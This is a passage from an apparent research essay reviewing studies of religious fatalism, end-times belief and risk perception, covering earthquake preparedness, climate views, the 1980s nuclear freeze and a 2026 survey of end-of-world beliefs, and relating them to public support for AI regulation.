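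The Lebanese figures come from Baytiyeh and Naja's *The effects of fatalism and denial on earthquake preparedness levels*. They asked students whether they had stored food and water, packed an emergency kit, made a family plan or practised drills. Few had, and the more fatalistic students had done less (a correlation of −0.42). This correlation probably exaggerates the influence of religion. Three of the four statements in the fatalism measure concern God, for example that he protects the righteous in an earthquake, but the fourth is that earthquakes "are something that we cannot prepare for". Students who agree with the fourth statement will naturally have prepared less, whether or not they are religious.

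*Religious Fatalism and Earthquake Preparedness among Turkish Muslims* (Türk, Ulusoy Doğmuş and Batmaz, 2025) reports a survey of university students in Turkey who had experienced an earthquake. It was conducted after the earthquakes of February 2023, which killed more than 50,000 people. The survey measured psychological preparedness, such as managing one's emotions and using information about a threat. Students who saw more danger felt less prepared. This link was strongest among the least fatalistic students and too weak to be statistically significant among the most fatalistic. Türk and colleagues conclude that fatalism leads students to do nothing to prepare, but these results don't show that. Belief in fate may have kept some frightened students from feeling helpless.

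Aceh lost more than 165,000 people in the earthquake and tsunami of December 2004. In *The role of knowledge and fatalism in college students* (2020), Aksa, Utaya and colleagues surveyed geography students there, whose courses include disaster education. The students averaged 83% on a short test about earthquakes, yet they gave an average rating of 3.87 out of 5 to the statement that no action can reduce an earthquake's damage. They saw earthquakes as signs from God, but gave an average of only 2.80 to the statement that God would probably help them during one.

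Fatalism was associated with lower perceived danger only in Aceh, but with less preparation in both countries where researchers measured it. This suggests that fatalism works mainly by making students doubt that they can do anything about an earthquake, even when they may know one is coming. The evidence is limited because all three surveys relied on students' own reports at a single time. They also covered only personal beliefs and preparation, and a student without an emergency kit may still want the government to enforce building codes.

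*The Relationship Between Religious Health Fatalism and Healthy Lifestyle Behaviors* (Tanrıkulu, Demir and Demir, 2025) provides a counter-example. It surveyed 175 survivors of the 2023 Turkish earthquakes who were living in a student dormitory. Those who believed more strongly that their health was in God's hands reported slightly healthier habits, with a correlation of 0.22. Older survivors scored higher on both measures, and adjusting for age with the published correlations reduces the figure to about 0.11, which is not statistically significant in a group of this size. Even so, the results show no sign that leaving one's health to God leads to neglecting it.

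### Precautions first, then trust

Many Muslim scholars argue that people misunderstand trust in God (*tawakkul*) if they think it makes precautions unnecessary. *Islamic perspectives in disaster* (Aksa, 2020) sets out their view that people must first seek knowledge of the danger (*ilmu*), then make every effort to reduce it (*ikhtiar*), and only then trust God with the result.

Aksa's argument draws on scripture and early Islamic history. The Qur'an teaches that God does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves. It also describes God warning Noah of the flood and telling him to prepare. When companions asked the early Muslim leader Umar whether avoiding a place with an epidemic meant fleeing God's decree, he answered that he was leaving one destiny for another. Aksa also argues against reading disasters as punishment for unbelief, noting that most of the dead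 in Aceh in 2004 were Muslims and that an earthquake there in 2016 damaged or destroyed 196 mosques.

No study described here tested whether teaching this argument makes people less fatalistic. Aksa's article, a review of other work, reports that extensive disaster education in Aceh after 2004 did not change students' belief that the tsunami was a punishment from God. The education may have failed to change this belief because it taught science without addressing the theology, but this is a guess.

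The nearest evidence comes from health care in Bangladesh, where the Islamic Foundation Bangladesh trained religious leaders to give advice about pregnancy and childbirth. *Impacts of religious leader training on maternal and child health* compares surveys from before and after the training. The odds of knowing key recommendations for pregnancy care more than doubled, while the share of births in health facilities rose only modestly. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that religious leaders can spread practical advice, with a larger effect on knowledge than on behaviour.

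### How believers in South Africa explain the climate

Unlike correlations, interviews can show how a person gets from a belief about God to a conclusion about what to do. For *Religious beliefs and climate change adaptation*, Schuman, Dokken and colleagues (2018) interviewed 103 people in Ikageng, Ventersdorp and Jouberton, three communities in South Africa's North West province. The religious participants were mostly Christians, and some also held traditional African beliefs.

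Some interviewees thought the climate was up to God. One said that "my perspective cannot change what already God has decided". Others saw climate change as God's punishment for abortion or murder, and one thought God delivered it through the ancestors. The interviewers may have encouraged religious answers, because they asked whether people could change their "beliefs" about the climate, and many took that word to mean religion.

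The researchers then picked 40 statements from the interviews and had smaller groups rank them from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). A computer program grouped similar rankings into five worldviews, two of them religious. Both religious worldviews gave the top score to "The climate is determined by God", but they differed on almost everything that matters for policy:

- In the fatalist worldview, the climate is a natural part of the world that people must accept, and burning fossil fuels does not change it.
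- In the other, climate change is a sign that the world is ending, yet fossil fuels are its main cause and people must act now to prevent further damage.

Worldviews in which God determines the climate therefore differed on whether people should act, and the one that included the end times favoured action. One man whose rankings matched that worldview explained his views with the stories of Noah and Sodom, and said that God had not approved the abnormal heat that was burning the crops. When the researchers asked him to choose the worldview closest to his own, he picked a secular one that calls for laws to protect the environment.

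Schuman and colleagues recorded what people said in interviews but did not measure adaptation, so their study doesn't establish their conclusion that religious beliefs influence how people adapt to climate change. The interviews also can't show how common each worldview is. They do show that a survey question about whether God controls the climate would group together people with opposite views of human action.

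### Doctrine, poverty and weak government

A tenant in an earthquake zone may think preparation is useless because a preacher has told her that God fixes the hour of every death, or because she can't afford to move and knows that no inspector will make her landlord strengthen the building. She might answer a survey question about fatalism the same way in either case, but religious teaching could change her mind only in the first.

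The best evidence that religious doctrine contributes to fatalism comes from Aceh, where the students were well educated and knew a lot about earthquakes. Aksa and colleagues suspect that the students learned their fatalism from religious leaders, most of whom had described the 2004 disaster as God's punishment. The researchers did not check which students had heard this message, or how safe the students thought local buildings were.

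The evidence that education matters is clearer. Among the Turkish survivors in the dormitory, the average score for religious health fatalism, on a scale from 17 to 85, was 68.7 for those who could not read and 48.0 for those with a university education. The link remained when Tanrıkulu and colleagues controlled for age, income and other characteristics. Survivors whose income did not cover their expenses were also more fatalistic than those who broke even, but income had no significant effect once the other characteristics were controlled for. In *Behavioral, Normative and Control Beliefs about Earthquake Preparedness*, the obstacles people named included lack of money and the idea that human will does not decide the outcome.

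Where government is weak, fatalism could be a fairly accurate view of one's situation. Christianity Today cites a calculation in *Nature* that 83% of earthquake deaths over 30 years occurred in countries with unusually high corruption. Türk and colleagues note that many Turkish buildings do not meet earthquake regulations, and think this makes people rely more on fate. *Challenges of community participation in health emergency and disaster risk management*, a study in Iran, traces fatalism partly to interpretations of religion and partly to a lack of local councils and associations through which people could act. One participant said inaccessible bureaucracies were "reinforcing the belief that their efforts are futile".

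A sense of control also matters apart from religion. *Correlates of earthquake cognitions and preparedness behavior in a victimized population* (Rüstemli and Karanci, 1999) surveyed 461 adults in the Turkish town of Erzincan 16 months after a major earthquake. Fear, perceived control and education predicted whether people expected another earthquake and prepared for it. In the 28-country climate data, perceived risk differed by about half a point between people with the lowest and highest sense of personal efficacy, which was more than it differed between frequent worshippers and people who never attend services.

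None of these studies measured doctrine, poverty and trust in institutions in the same people, so nobody can say how much each contributes to fatalism. Researchers who blame religion for fatalism in poor and badly governed countries have usually not ruled out poverty or distrust of institutions as causes.

### Missing evidence on AI

None of the researchers in this section asked about AI, so their work provides no comparable evidence on it for Muslims in the Middle East, North Africa and Indonesia, for Buddhists and Hindus in Asia, or for African Christians who also hold traditional beliefs. A survey in Chile covered religion and anxiety about AI, but its findings cannot be assumed to apply to these groups. In *'Rain has to do with God's will'*, a study of southern Morocco, Ou-Salah, Verschraegen and Van Praag note that data from Muslim communities are relatively rare even on environmental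 risks.

The earthquake findings may also not apply well to AI. A student in Beirut can store water and practise drills even if her government does nothing, but she cannot test an AI system or audit the company that built it. Doubts about government should therefore matter more for AI than for household preparation. Researchers surveying any of these countries would need to ask separately whether people believe God has already decided what AI will do to humanity and whether they think their government could make AI companies obey a law.

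## Nuclear weapons and Armageddon in the 1980s

Of the dangers that researchers have studied alongside religious belief, nuclear weapons most resemble AI. People built them on purpose, a nuclear war could have destroyed civilisation, and in the early 1980s a mass movement campaigned for limits. The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons. In 1982 ten states and 37 cities and counties held referendums on a freeze, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. New Jersey's non-binding question described a freeze as a first step towards balanced reductions and proposed spending the savings on human needs and tax cuts. Many Americans thought that the Bible had foretold a nuclear war, which ought to have made a freeze look pointless to them.

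### Prophecy and the bomb

In the best-known survey, conducted by the research foundation Public Agenda in 1984, 39% agreed that when the Bible predicts the earth's destruction by fire, "it's telling us that a nuclear war is inevitable", as the folklorist Daniel Wojcik quotes it in *The End of the World As We Know It*. The historian Paul Boyer's *Fallout* (1998) adds that 25% were convinced God would spare them personally. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Framing the debate on nuclear weapons*, Public Agenda worked with Brown University to study public opinion and set out the choices on nuclear policy for voters in that year's election.

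The same public wanted arms control. In *Public mood* (1984), Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble of Public Agenda concluded that Americans no longer thought their country could win or survive a nuclear war, and were ready for more far-reaching agreements with the Soviet Union. In other polls of the period, 77% supported a nuclear freeze by both sides. If both percentages hold for the same population, at least 16% of adults must have both agreed with the prophecy statement and supported a freeze. That is four in ten of those who agreed with it, and the true share was probably much higher.

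People who agree with the statement also differ greatly in how strongly they believe it. In a 1983 Gallup poll, 62% had "no doubts" that Jesus would return. But according to Christianity Today's *If The Rapture Occurs, This Magazine Will Be Blank*, Boyer estimated that the committed core, who attended conferences and bought paperbacks on prophecy, numbered perhaps 8 million, or about one adult in twenty.

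The core believed in premillennialism. In the version that most prophecy writers taught, God will first take all true believers up to heaven in the Rapture. Years of disaster on earth will follow, ending in the battle of Armageddon, and Christ will then return to reign for a thousand years. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), the decade's best-selling nonfiction book, identified the disasters with nuclear war. Boyer found three recurring ideas in this literature: nobody can prevent the war, it will lead to something glorious, and believers will escape it. Chuck Smith, a Californian preacher, wrote in 1977, "Just be thankful that you're not going to be around!" A reader who accepted all this could agree that the danger was real and still deny that the war would be a loss to her, or that a treaty could help.

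But premillennialists drew different political conclusions from the doctrine in different decades. Around 1960, prophecy writers dismissed the government's case for nuclear strength and bomb shelters because they believed no weapon or shelter could save a doomed world. By 1981 Lindsey was arguing that the Bible "supports building a powerful military force", including more missiles. If God has fixed the outcome, extra missiles are as useless as a treaty, so the doctrine cannot explain the new enthusiasm for them. Boyer links that enthusiasm to conservative Protestants' move into Republican politics.

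Individual preachers also saw a role for human effort. In 1983 Jerry Falwell, the founder of the conservative group Moral Majority, called the freeze campaign a "suicidal effort", but he also said that Americans had a duty to negotiate and seek sensible arms controls. The evangelist Billy Graham went further in Moscow in 1982, proposing a disarmament programme that would end in a ban on all nuclear weapons. He later argued that God may delay foretold events in response to what people do.

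President Ronald Reagan worried critics most, because he had wondered aloud whether his generation would see Armageddon. During the 1984 election campaign, 100 religious leaders signed a statement against the "ideology of nuclear Armageddon". Christianity Today's *Critics Fear that Reagan Is Swayed by Those Who Believe* treats the statement as plainly aimed at him. Reagan answered in a televised debate that his interest was philosophical and that he had never said the country should plan for Armageddon. Three years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

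Boyer doubts that many believers wanted to hasten the end. He thinks prophecy mainly made them passive, and he cites a Baptist pastor near Dallas who said in 1989 that many of his parishioners were not much concerned about nuclear war. Belief in providence led some of them to think God would never permit it, while belief in the end times led others to think that if it came it would be part of God's plan. This is one pastor's impression, and it would take a survey to show how common the pattern was.

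### What evangelicals thought of a freeze

Leaders on both sides thought evangelical opinion was open to persuasion. In December 1982 the National Association of Evangelicals (1982) invited Reagan to its convention, warned him that well-known evangelicals were drawing others towards the freeze, and suggested that he talk about defence. *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the National Association of Evangelicals* (Reagan, 1983), delivered the following March, opposed the freeze and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". The association stayed neutral. *Christianity Today* reported that its leader, who was on stage, did not applaud the passage about the freeze, and that he estimated at least a quarter of the members rejected either all war or nuclear war.

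Two months after the speech, the association had Gallup interview 1,540 adults. Gallup counted people as evangelical if they called themselves born again, believed the Bible to be God's inspired word and had urged others to believe in Jesus. Seventeen percent, or about 260 people, qualified. The first three rows of the table come from Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983), and the last row follows from them.

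| View of an immediate, verifiable freeze by both countries | Evangelicals | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60% | 75% |
| Opposed | 18% | 16% |
| No opinion | 22% | 9% |
| In favour, among those with an opinion | 77% | 82% |

Most of the 15-point gap comes from evangelicals who had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, the gap is about five points, which could easily be chance in a sample with so few evangelicals. A consultant to Gallup suggested that evangelicals knew less about the issue because fewer had been to college (19%, compared with 30% of the public) and more lived in rural areas.

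This support depended heavily on the word "verifiable". About three-quarters of evangelicals, and a similar share of the public, did not believe that the Soviet Union would allow inspectors into its weapons sites. Only 15% of evangelicals and 22% of the public favoured a freeze by the United States alone. Many people evidently liked the policy but expected it to fail because of Soviet behaviour, a judgement that did not depend on scripture.

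Evangelicals did differ from others about what causes wars. Only 19% thought the continuing arms build-up was the greater risk, compared with 31% of other adults, and more than half thought it more dangerous for the United States to fall behind. A person can hold that view and still want a freeze that leaves the two sides level. The following year, a study found that evangelical voters tended to favour both a freeze and higher defence spending, according to Christianity Today's *A Study Finds No Connection between Christian Beliefs and Political Party Affiliation* (1984).

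None of this evidence isolates end-times belief, because someone could meet Gallup's definition of an evangelical without expecting the end soon. To find out whether the belief itself turned people against a freeze, researchers would have had to measure end-times belief, political views and support for a freeze in the same people. Few tried, and Boyer notes that studies of nuclear attitudes rarely asked about religious belief at all.

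The closest work is political scientist Ted Jelen's analysis of a national election survey from 1990–91. *Religion and American Public Opinion* (Guth 2019), a review of the field, describes it as the only study to relate several measures of religion to a good number of foreign policy questions. Jelen and others found that belonging to an evangelical church, holding orthodox doctrine and being highly committed were all associated with stronger anti-communism and support for higher defence spending. Prophecy belief had one well-documented effect on foreign policy views, greater support for an alliance with Israel.

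Politics explains part of the pattern. *Religious Sources of Defence-Spending Attitudes in the United States* (2019), which covers opinion from 1982 onwards, attributes much of the link between religion and views on defence spending to party and ideology, though evangelicals still stood out. But views on defence spending are a poor guide to views on the freeze, since evangelicals tended to support both. It is unknown whether end-times believers opposed a freeze more than other people with the same politics.

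### Fear without action

Most Americans, whatever their religion, expected to die if a nuclear war came, yet did nothing to prevent one. The psychologist Susan Fiske examined this contrast in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a chapter that draws on more than 50 studies, and more briefly in a review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987).

People put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average in a Pittsburgh survey, and at one in two in a Chicago survey. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Together, these answers imply that people gave themselves roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. They reported fear when an interviewer raised the subject, but seldom worried about it otherwise. They also did not write to politicians, sign petitions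 or give money to campaigns.

Fiske thinks the active minority differed from the majority in that they thought about nuclear war often and believed they could do something about it. In a 1983 study, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw had compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. The table combines their results with Fiske's account of everyone else.

| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | What they did |
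|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote to Congress, gave money, joined groups |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food, planned evacuations |
| Most people | No | No | Told pollsters they favoured a freeze |

The activists and the survivalists both took the danger seriously, and each group did what it thought would work. Sharon Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's intentions. People were more willing to join antinuclear activities if they thought nuclear war both likely and severe, felt capable of political action, and believed such action worked. These are correlations, and campaigning may itself give people confidence, so a low sense of efficacy could partly result from inaction.

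Fiske does not regard the majority as irrational, since one person's letter hardly changes the odds of a war, and someone who knows this can be frightened and still stay at home. *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era* (2012), a chapter of Wojcik's book, observes that many people without religious reasons also considered nuclear destruction inevitable. One survey that Fiske cites identified "altruistic fatalists", who thought nobody could prevent nuclear war and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

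The efficacy studies explain who acted but not who supported a freeze, because more than three-quarters of the public supported one, including a great many people who thought citizens were powerless. Fatalism about nuclear war therefore seems to have reduced volunteering and letter-writing more than it reduced approval in polls. Reagan undercut the campaign in 1983 by proposing a defence against missiles, and a majority that did little beyond answering surveys could not force a freeze.

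Frightening people did not help much either. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and dozens of researchers measured its effects. Viewers came to expect a bleaker life after a nuclear war. Whether or not they had watched, people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and felt more hopeless. Researchers repeatedly found no change in viewers' opinions on arms control or defence spending, or in their belief that they could influence policy. Some viewers rang antinuclear groups, mostly for information.

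Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for AI rules in the 2023 AIMS survey, but the nuclear case is a reason not to treat this as proof that scarier messages would produce more support. The nuclear case is not a perfect test, because support for a freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise. Still, it suggests pairing a warning with something people can do, as Fiske recommended. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) went further, arguing that activists' frightening tactics had numbed many people, and called for anger, love, hope and action instead.

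### The Catholic bishops' letter

In May 1983, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops issued *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter that condemned the arms race and called for cuts in nuclear and other weapons. A national survey asked about military spending before and after the letter, so it offers a rare chance to see whether religious leaders can shift opinion on a man-made danger.

The sociologist and priest Andrew Greeley compared Catholics' answers in the 1983 and 1984 General Social Surveys, each of which used a new sample of Americans. In "Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb", published in April 1985, he reported a 20% increase in opposition to weapons spending.

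Kenneth Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, accepts that Catholic opinion moved sharply but finds that the change did not last. Greeley's analysis ended when the shift was at its peak. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were five points more likely than Protestants to think the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter.

Even the peak is uncertain. The survey asked about "the military, armaments and defense", not nuclear weapons, which were the bishops' main target. In 1984 it also tried out new wordings, so only a third of its about 1,500 respondents, including little more than 100 Catholics, got the original question. When Wald added the people who got a second, similar wording, the result hardly changed. But Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found that Catholics differed from Protestants only on the original wording, and inferred that the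 two groups held much the same views. Wald replies that the original question was more precise.

Two details suggest that the letter caused the shift. Catholics' views on domestic spending stayed stable, so they had not become more liberal about everything. The shift was also greatest among Catholics with strong ties to the church, whom the bishops would be expected to influence most, even though this group had historically been more nationalistic than other Catholics. But Guth notes that the Vietnam War may already have begun to reverse the link between Catholic commitment and militancy.

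How the letter reached people is less clear. Four years later, fewer than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with it. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In a 1989 survey, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had heard guidance on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, had predicted in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* that the letter would have minimal long-term effect if it ended up in a filing cabinet.

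Wald suggests that Catholics may have picked up the bishops' ideas without knowing where they came from. Other researchers, including two who ran an experiment, found that knowing the bishops had written the letter made people neither more nor less likely to accept its message. The news coverage and the arguments may therefore have influenced people more than the bishops' authority did. The effect faded when parish priests did not keep raising the subject, and the effect of the more recent papal letters on climate and AI could fade for the same reason.

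### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and a freeze needed the consent of a hostile one, which is why doubts about Soviet inspections weighed so heavily in the Gallup poll. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a legislature can order those in its own country to test their systems without waiting for a treaty, though voters may still worry that foreign competitors will go ahead. Supporters of AI rules have to believe that governments can limit what companies do, but not that governments will limit themselves, as supporters of a freeze did.

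Ordinary people also did not use nuclear weapons, so voters who supported a freeze gave up no product, and those in New Jersey could even expect a tax cut. People who rely on AI at work may feel that they would lose something if it were limited.

The largest difference from AI is that nobody had to persuade the public that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Two cities had been destroyed, and by August 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, according to Eberhart (2020). Religious belief could therefore do little to change whether people thought the danger was real, and mainly affected what they thought it meant and whether they thought anyone could stop it. Many people have yet to decide whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If religion matters most among people who doubt a threat, as it did in Djupe and Burge's climate data, belief that God protects humanity could reduce support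 for AI rules more than it reduced support for a nuclear freeze.

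## End-of-the-world beliefs and five global risks

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) measures five beliefs about how the world will end and compares them with people's responses to five kinds of global risk, one of which includes AI. Other studies of religion and catastrophe usually cover one danger at a time and ask only a question or two about God. Matthew Billet led the research as a doctoral student in psychology at the University of British Columbia and has since moved to the University of California, Irvine.

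The beliefs in this study are broader than end-times belief, because a person can expect the world to end for reasons other than scripture. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the Earth.

### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Billet's team doubted this was enough to predict what people would do, since some doomsday movements had started revolutions while others had sat and waited. The team developed the End of World Beliefs Scale through six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. The scale uses 25 items to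 measure five beliefs. The statements in the table illustrate each belief and are not the scale's own wording.

| Belief | What it measures | Illustrative statement |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | The world will end while I am alive. |
| Human cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | Human beings will be responsible for the end of the world. |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | God will bring the world to an end. |
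| Personal control | How much influence a person has over it | What I do can affect how the world ends. |
| Good or bad end | Whether the end will turn out well | The end of the world will lead to something better. |

A person can agree with both the second and the third statement, for example if they believe God will use a nuclear war to end history. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the beliefs were also distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

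The scale does not measure the providential belief that God will keep humanity safe. Someone who is sure God would never let humanity die out may also think God will end the world when he chooses, and would then score high on divine cause. Someone who fears God's judgement next year could get the same score. Results for divine cause therefore cannot show the effect of trust in God's protection.

### How many people expect the end

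The main study was a survey of 1,409 American adults in mid-2025. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The participants' average age was 50.

Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of this sample, about 407 people, agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The figure is only a rough guide to the country as a whole, because the researchers probably recruited more Jews and Muslims than a random sample would include. Together, these groups make up about 3% of American adults, so a random sample of this size would include around 40 of them, too few to compare with other groups. The figure is lower than the 39% who told the Pew Research Center in 2022 that humanity was living in the end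 times, but people can believe that the end times have begun without expecting the world to end in their lifetime.

Of the Christian groups, evangelicals scored highest on believing that the end is near, that God will cause it and that it will be good. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs. People with no religion thought the end was further off, did not expect God to cause it and did not think it would be good, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause it. Younger people generally held stronger beliefs about the end than older people, but the beliefs did not weaken with age among evangelicals and seemed to grow stronger with age among Muslims.

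An older poll suggested that people react differently to extinction caused by God and extinction caused by humans. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of those polled, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to cause it, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about that. The figures were 70% and 66% for nuclear weapons, and 44% and 46% for AI. YouGov did not ask why so many people expected an act of God without worrying about it. The AI figures are now out of date. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey by Yahoo News and YouGov in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

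### One risk for each person

After completing the scale, each participant read about one category of risk, which the researchers assigned at random. The categories came from the World Economic Forum, and DW gives examples of each:

- economic, such as a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains
- environmental, such as natural disasters or a failure to limit climate change
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war or the collapse of states
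- societal, such as a pandemic or the loss of social cohesion
- technological, such as AI or disinformation

Participants then answered questions about three outcomes. Perceived risk was how severe they thought the danger was. Tolerance of risk was how willing they were to accept it despite the harm it could do. A person can see a danger as severe and still tolerate it, like a motorcyclist who knows the road is dangerous but rides anyway. Support for extreme action was how willing they were to back three drastic responses: spending 10% of US gross domestic product on the danger, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

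The next table combines what four sources report about people who held each belief more strongly: Petrova, StudyFinds, and statements from UC Irvine (*Apocalypse now*) and UBC Psychology (*Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*). The sources give the direction of each link but not its size. A dash means none of them mentions a link.

| Belief | Perceived risk | Tolerance of risk | Support for extreme action |
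|---|---|---|---|
| The end is close | Higher | – | More |
| Humans will cause it | Higher | – | More, according to the universities |
| God will cause it | – | – | Less |
| I have some control over it | – | Higher | More |
| It will be good | – | Higher | More |

The entry for human cause and extreme action is the least certain. The universities report that people who believed both that the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action, treating them as a single group. Petrova reports the two beliefs separately and links belief in human cause only to perceived risk.

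People who believed in a divine cause were less supportive of action, but apparently did not see less danger. If that is right, people who expect God to end the world accept that a pandemic or a nuclear war would be terrible, but doubt that anyone should or could take drastic steps against it. In the earthquake surveys in Lebanon and Turkey, the more fatalistic students likewise saw slightly more danger but had prepared less. A campaign that only told such people how dangerous AI is would not address their doubts about whether anyone should or could act.

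The result for closeness contradicts the discounting argument, in which people who expect the world to end soon see little point in protecting the future. Billet told UC Irvine that these believers "care deeply" about the future. The survey doesn't quite show that, because someone can support drastic measures out of fear for next year. The discounting argument could also fail simply because it assumes that the world will end for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a person thinks nuclear war will end the world, a measure against nuclear war protects everything she values, and the sooner she expects the war, the more urgent the measure is.

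Pew's 2022 figures seem to conflict with this, because people who said humanity was living in the end times were less worried about climate change than others. But "the end times" is a religious phrase, so people who say yes to it probably believe both that the end is close and that God will cause it. In Billet's data, these two beliefs have opposite associations with support for action. Pew also did not adjust its comparison for politics, while Billet and colleagues controlled for conservatism.

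The same conflict can occur within one person, which makes it risky to predict how a religious group will respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-standard-deviation increase in the belief that the end is close raises support for action by 0.2 standard deviations, while the same increase in belief in a divine cause lowers it by 0.2 and in belief in a good end raises it by 0.1. An evangelical who is one standard deviation above average on all three would be 0.1 standard deviations more supportive than average, despite her belief in a divine cause. With slightly different numbers, she would be less supportive than average.

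### Why would anyone fight a good ending?

People who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate global risks, but also more willing to support extreme action against them. Billet and colleagues call the result puzzling, because someone who looks forward to the end has little reason to prevent it. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain the result, and neither did.

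The tolerance is easier to explain than the action. Billet suggested to DW that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) offers some experimental support. In two of its five studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who did not. But in the other three, the believers became more resistant to scientific evidence of humanity's end after thinking about symbolic immortality, meaning the ways people live on through what they leave behind. Belief in a soul may therefore make extinction easier to contemplate, but only while people are not thinking about what they would leave behind.

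Some religious traditions give believers work to do before a good ending. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the medieval historian Matthew Gabriele, who was not involved in the study, finds its result counterintuitive and says he would like to understand it better. He also contrasts Calvinists, whose belief in predestination leaves them little influence over sacred history, with Catholic and Orthodox Christians, who could hope to delay the end by supporting a divinely anointed king or a moral reform. Saunders and colleagues mention a study of mostly young evangelical students for whom the apocalypse meant possible renewal rather than outright destruction, and a person might well want to help bring about a renewal.

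One of the three extreme actions was to overthrow the government and the whole social order, which suggests another explanation. People who hope that the present order will give way to a better one may like that idea for its own sake, whatever risk it is supposed to address. The researchers could test this by analysing the three actions separately. If people who expect a good end mainly support the overthrow and are lukewarm about the spending, little would remain to be explained.

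A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also produce the result. People with this habit would tend to say that the end will be good, that they can tolerate the risk, and that they support martial law. The high scores of Muslim participants on every belief would fit this explanation, though they might equally reflect a tradition of teaching about the last days. The result for belief in a divine cause counts against this explanation, because a habit of agreeing should have raised support for extreme action among those believers too.

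### How much the beliefs explain

StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk and about 16% in risk tolerance. It gives no figure for support for extreme action, the outcome closest to policy.

Explaining 15% of the variation means that beliefs about the end only slightly improve a guess about how severe any one participant thought the danger was. A researcher who guessed the average every time would have a typical error of one standard deviation. If she knew each person's beliefs about the end, her error would fall to √(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.92 standard deviations. Still, 15% is a lot for opinion research. In the 2023 AIMS survey, demographic factors, politics and exposure to AI together explained only 6–8% of the variation in support for AI policies.

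StudyFinds misleadingly compares the 15% with a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism. Felton's quotation from the paper shows that political orientation explains less than 6% of the variation in end-of-the-world *beliefs*. That figure doesn't measure how well politics predicts perceived risk.

The smaller figure also limits how much of the result could come from politics. If political orientation explains less than 6% of the variation in a belief, the correlation between the two is below √0.06 ≈ 0.24. Even if politics had a correlation of 0.5 with perceived risk, it could create a correlation of only about 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 between the belief and perceived risk. By comparison, an explained share of 15% corresponds to a correlation of √0.15 ≈ 0.39. Politics therefore cannot account for most of this correlation, although it accounted for most of the gap between believers and non-believers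 in the American climate data.

Two other problems are more serious. First, some of the questions measure nearly the same opinion, such as whether humans will destroy the world and whether nuclear war is a severe danger. Second, cause and effect could run backwards, since someone frightened by news about AI or the climate may conclude that the end must be near. Both problems affect the result for divine cause less. It is hard to see why opposing martial law would make anyone believe that God will end the world.

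The data are correlational, so they cannot settle this, and studies of the COVID-19 pandemic give reason not to assume that such beliefs drive behaviour. In *Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults*, people who saw the pandemic in apocalyptic terms took fewer precautions, but the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for religiosity, party and demographic factors. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world were consistently linked to how threatening they found a pandemic. Experiments that tried to change those beliefs did not change perceptions of the threat, though they may have been too brief to alter a deep conviction. Kane and Perry did change opinion on climate change with a single article, but they varied what people read about control of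 the Earth, and nobody has yet tried the same with beliefs about how the world will end.

All the participants were in the United States or Canada and either belonged to a Jewish, Christian or Muslim tradition or had no religion. The researchers tested the connection between end-of-the-world beliefs and global risks only in the United States. Hindus and Buddhists, many of whom think of time as a cycle, may not find the questions meaningful.

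### What this means for AI rules

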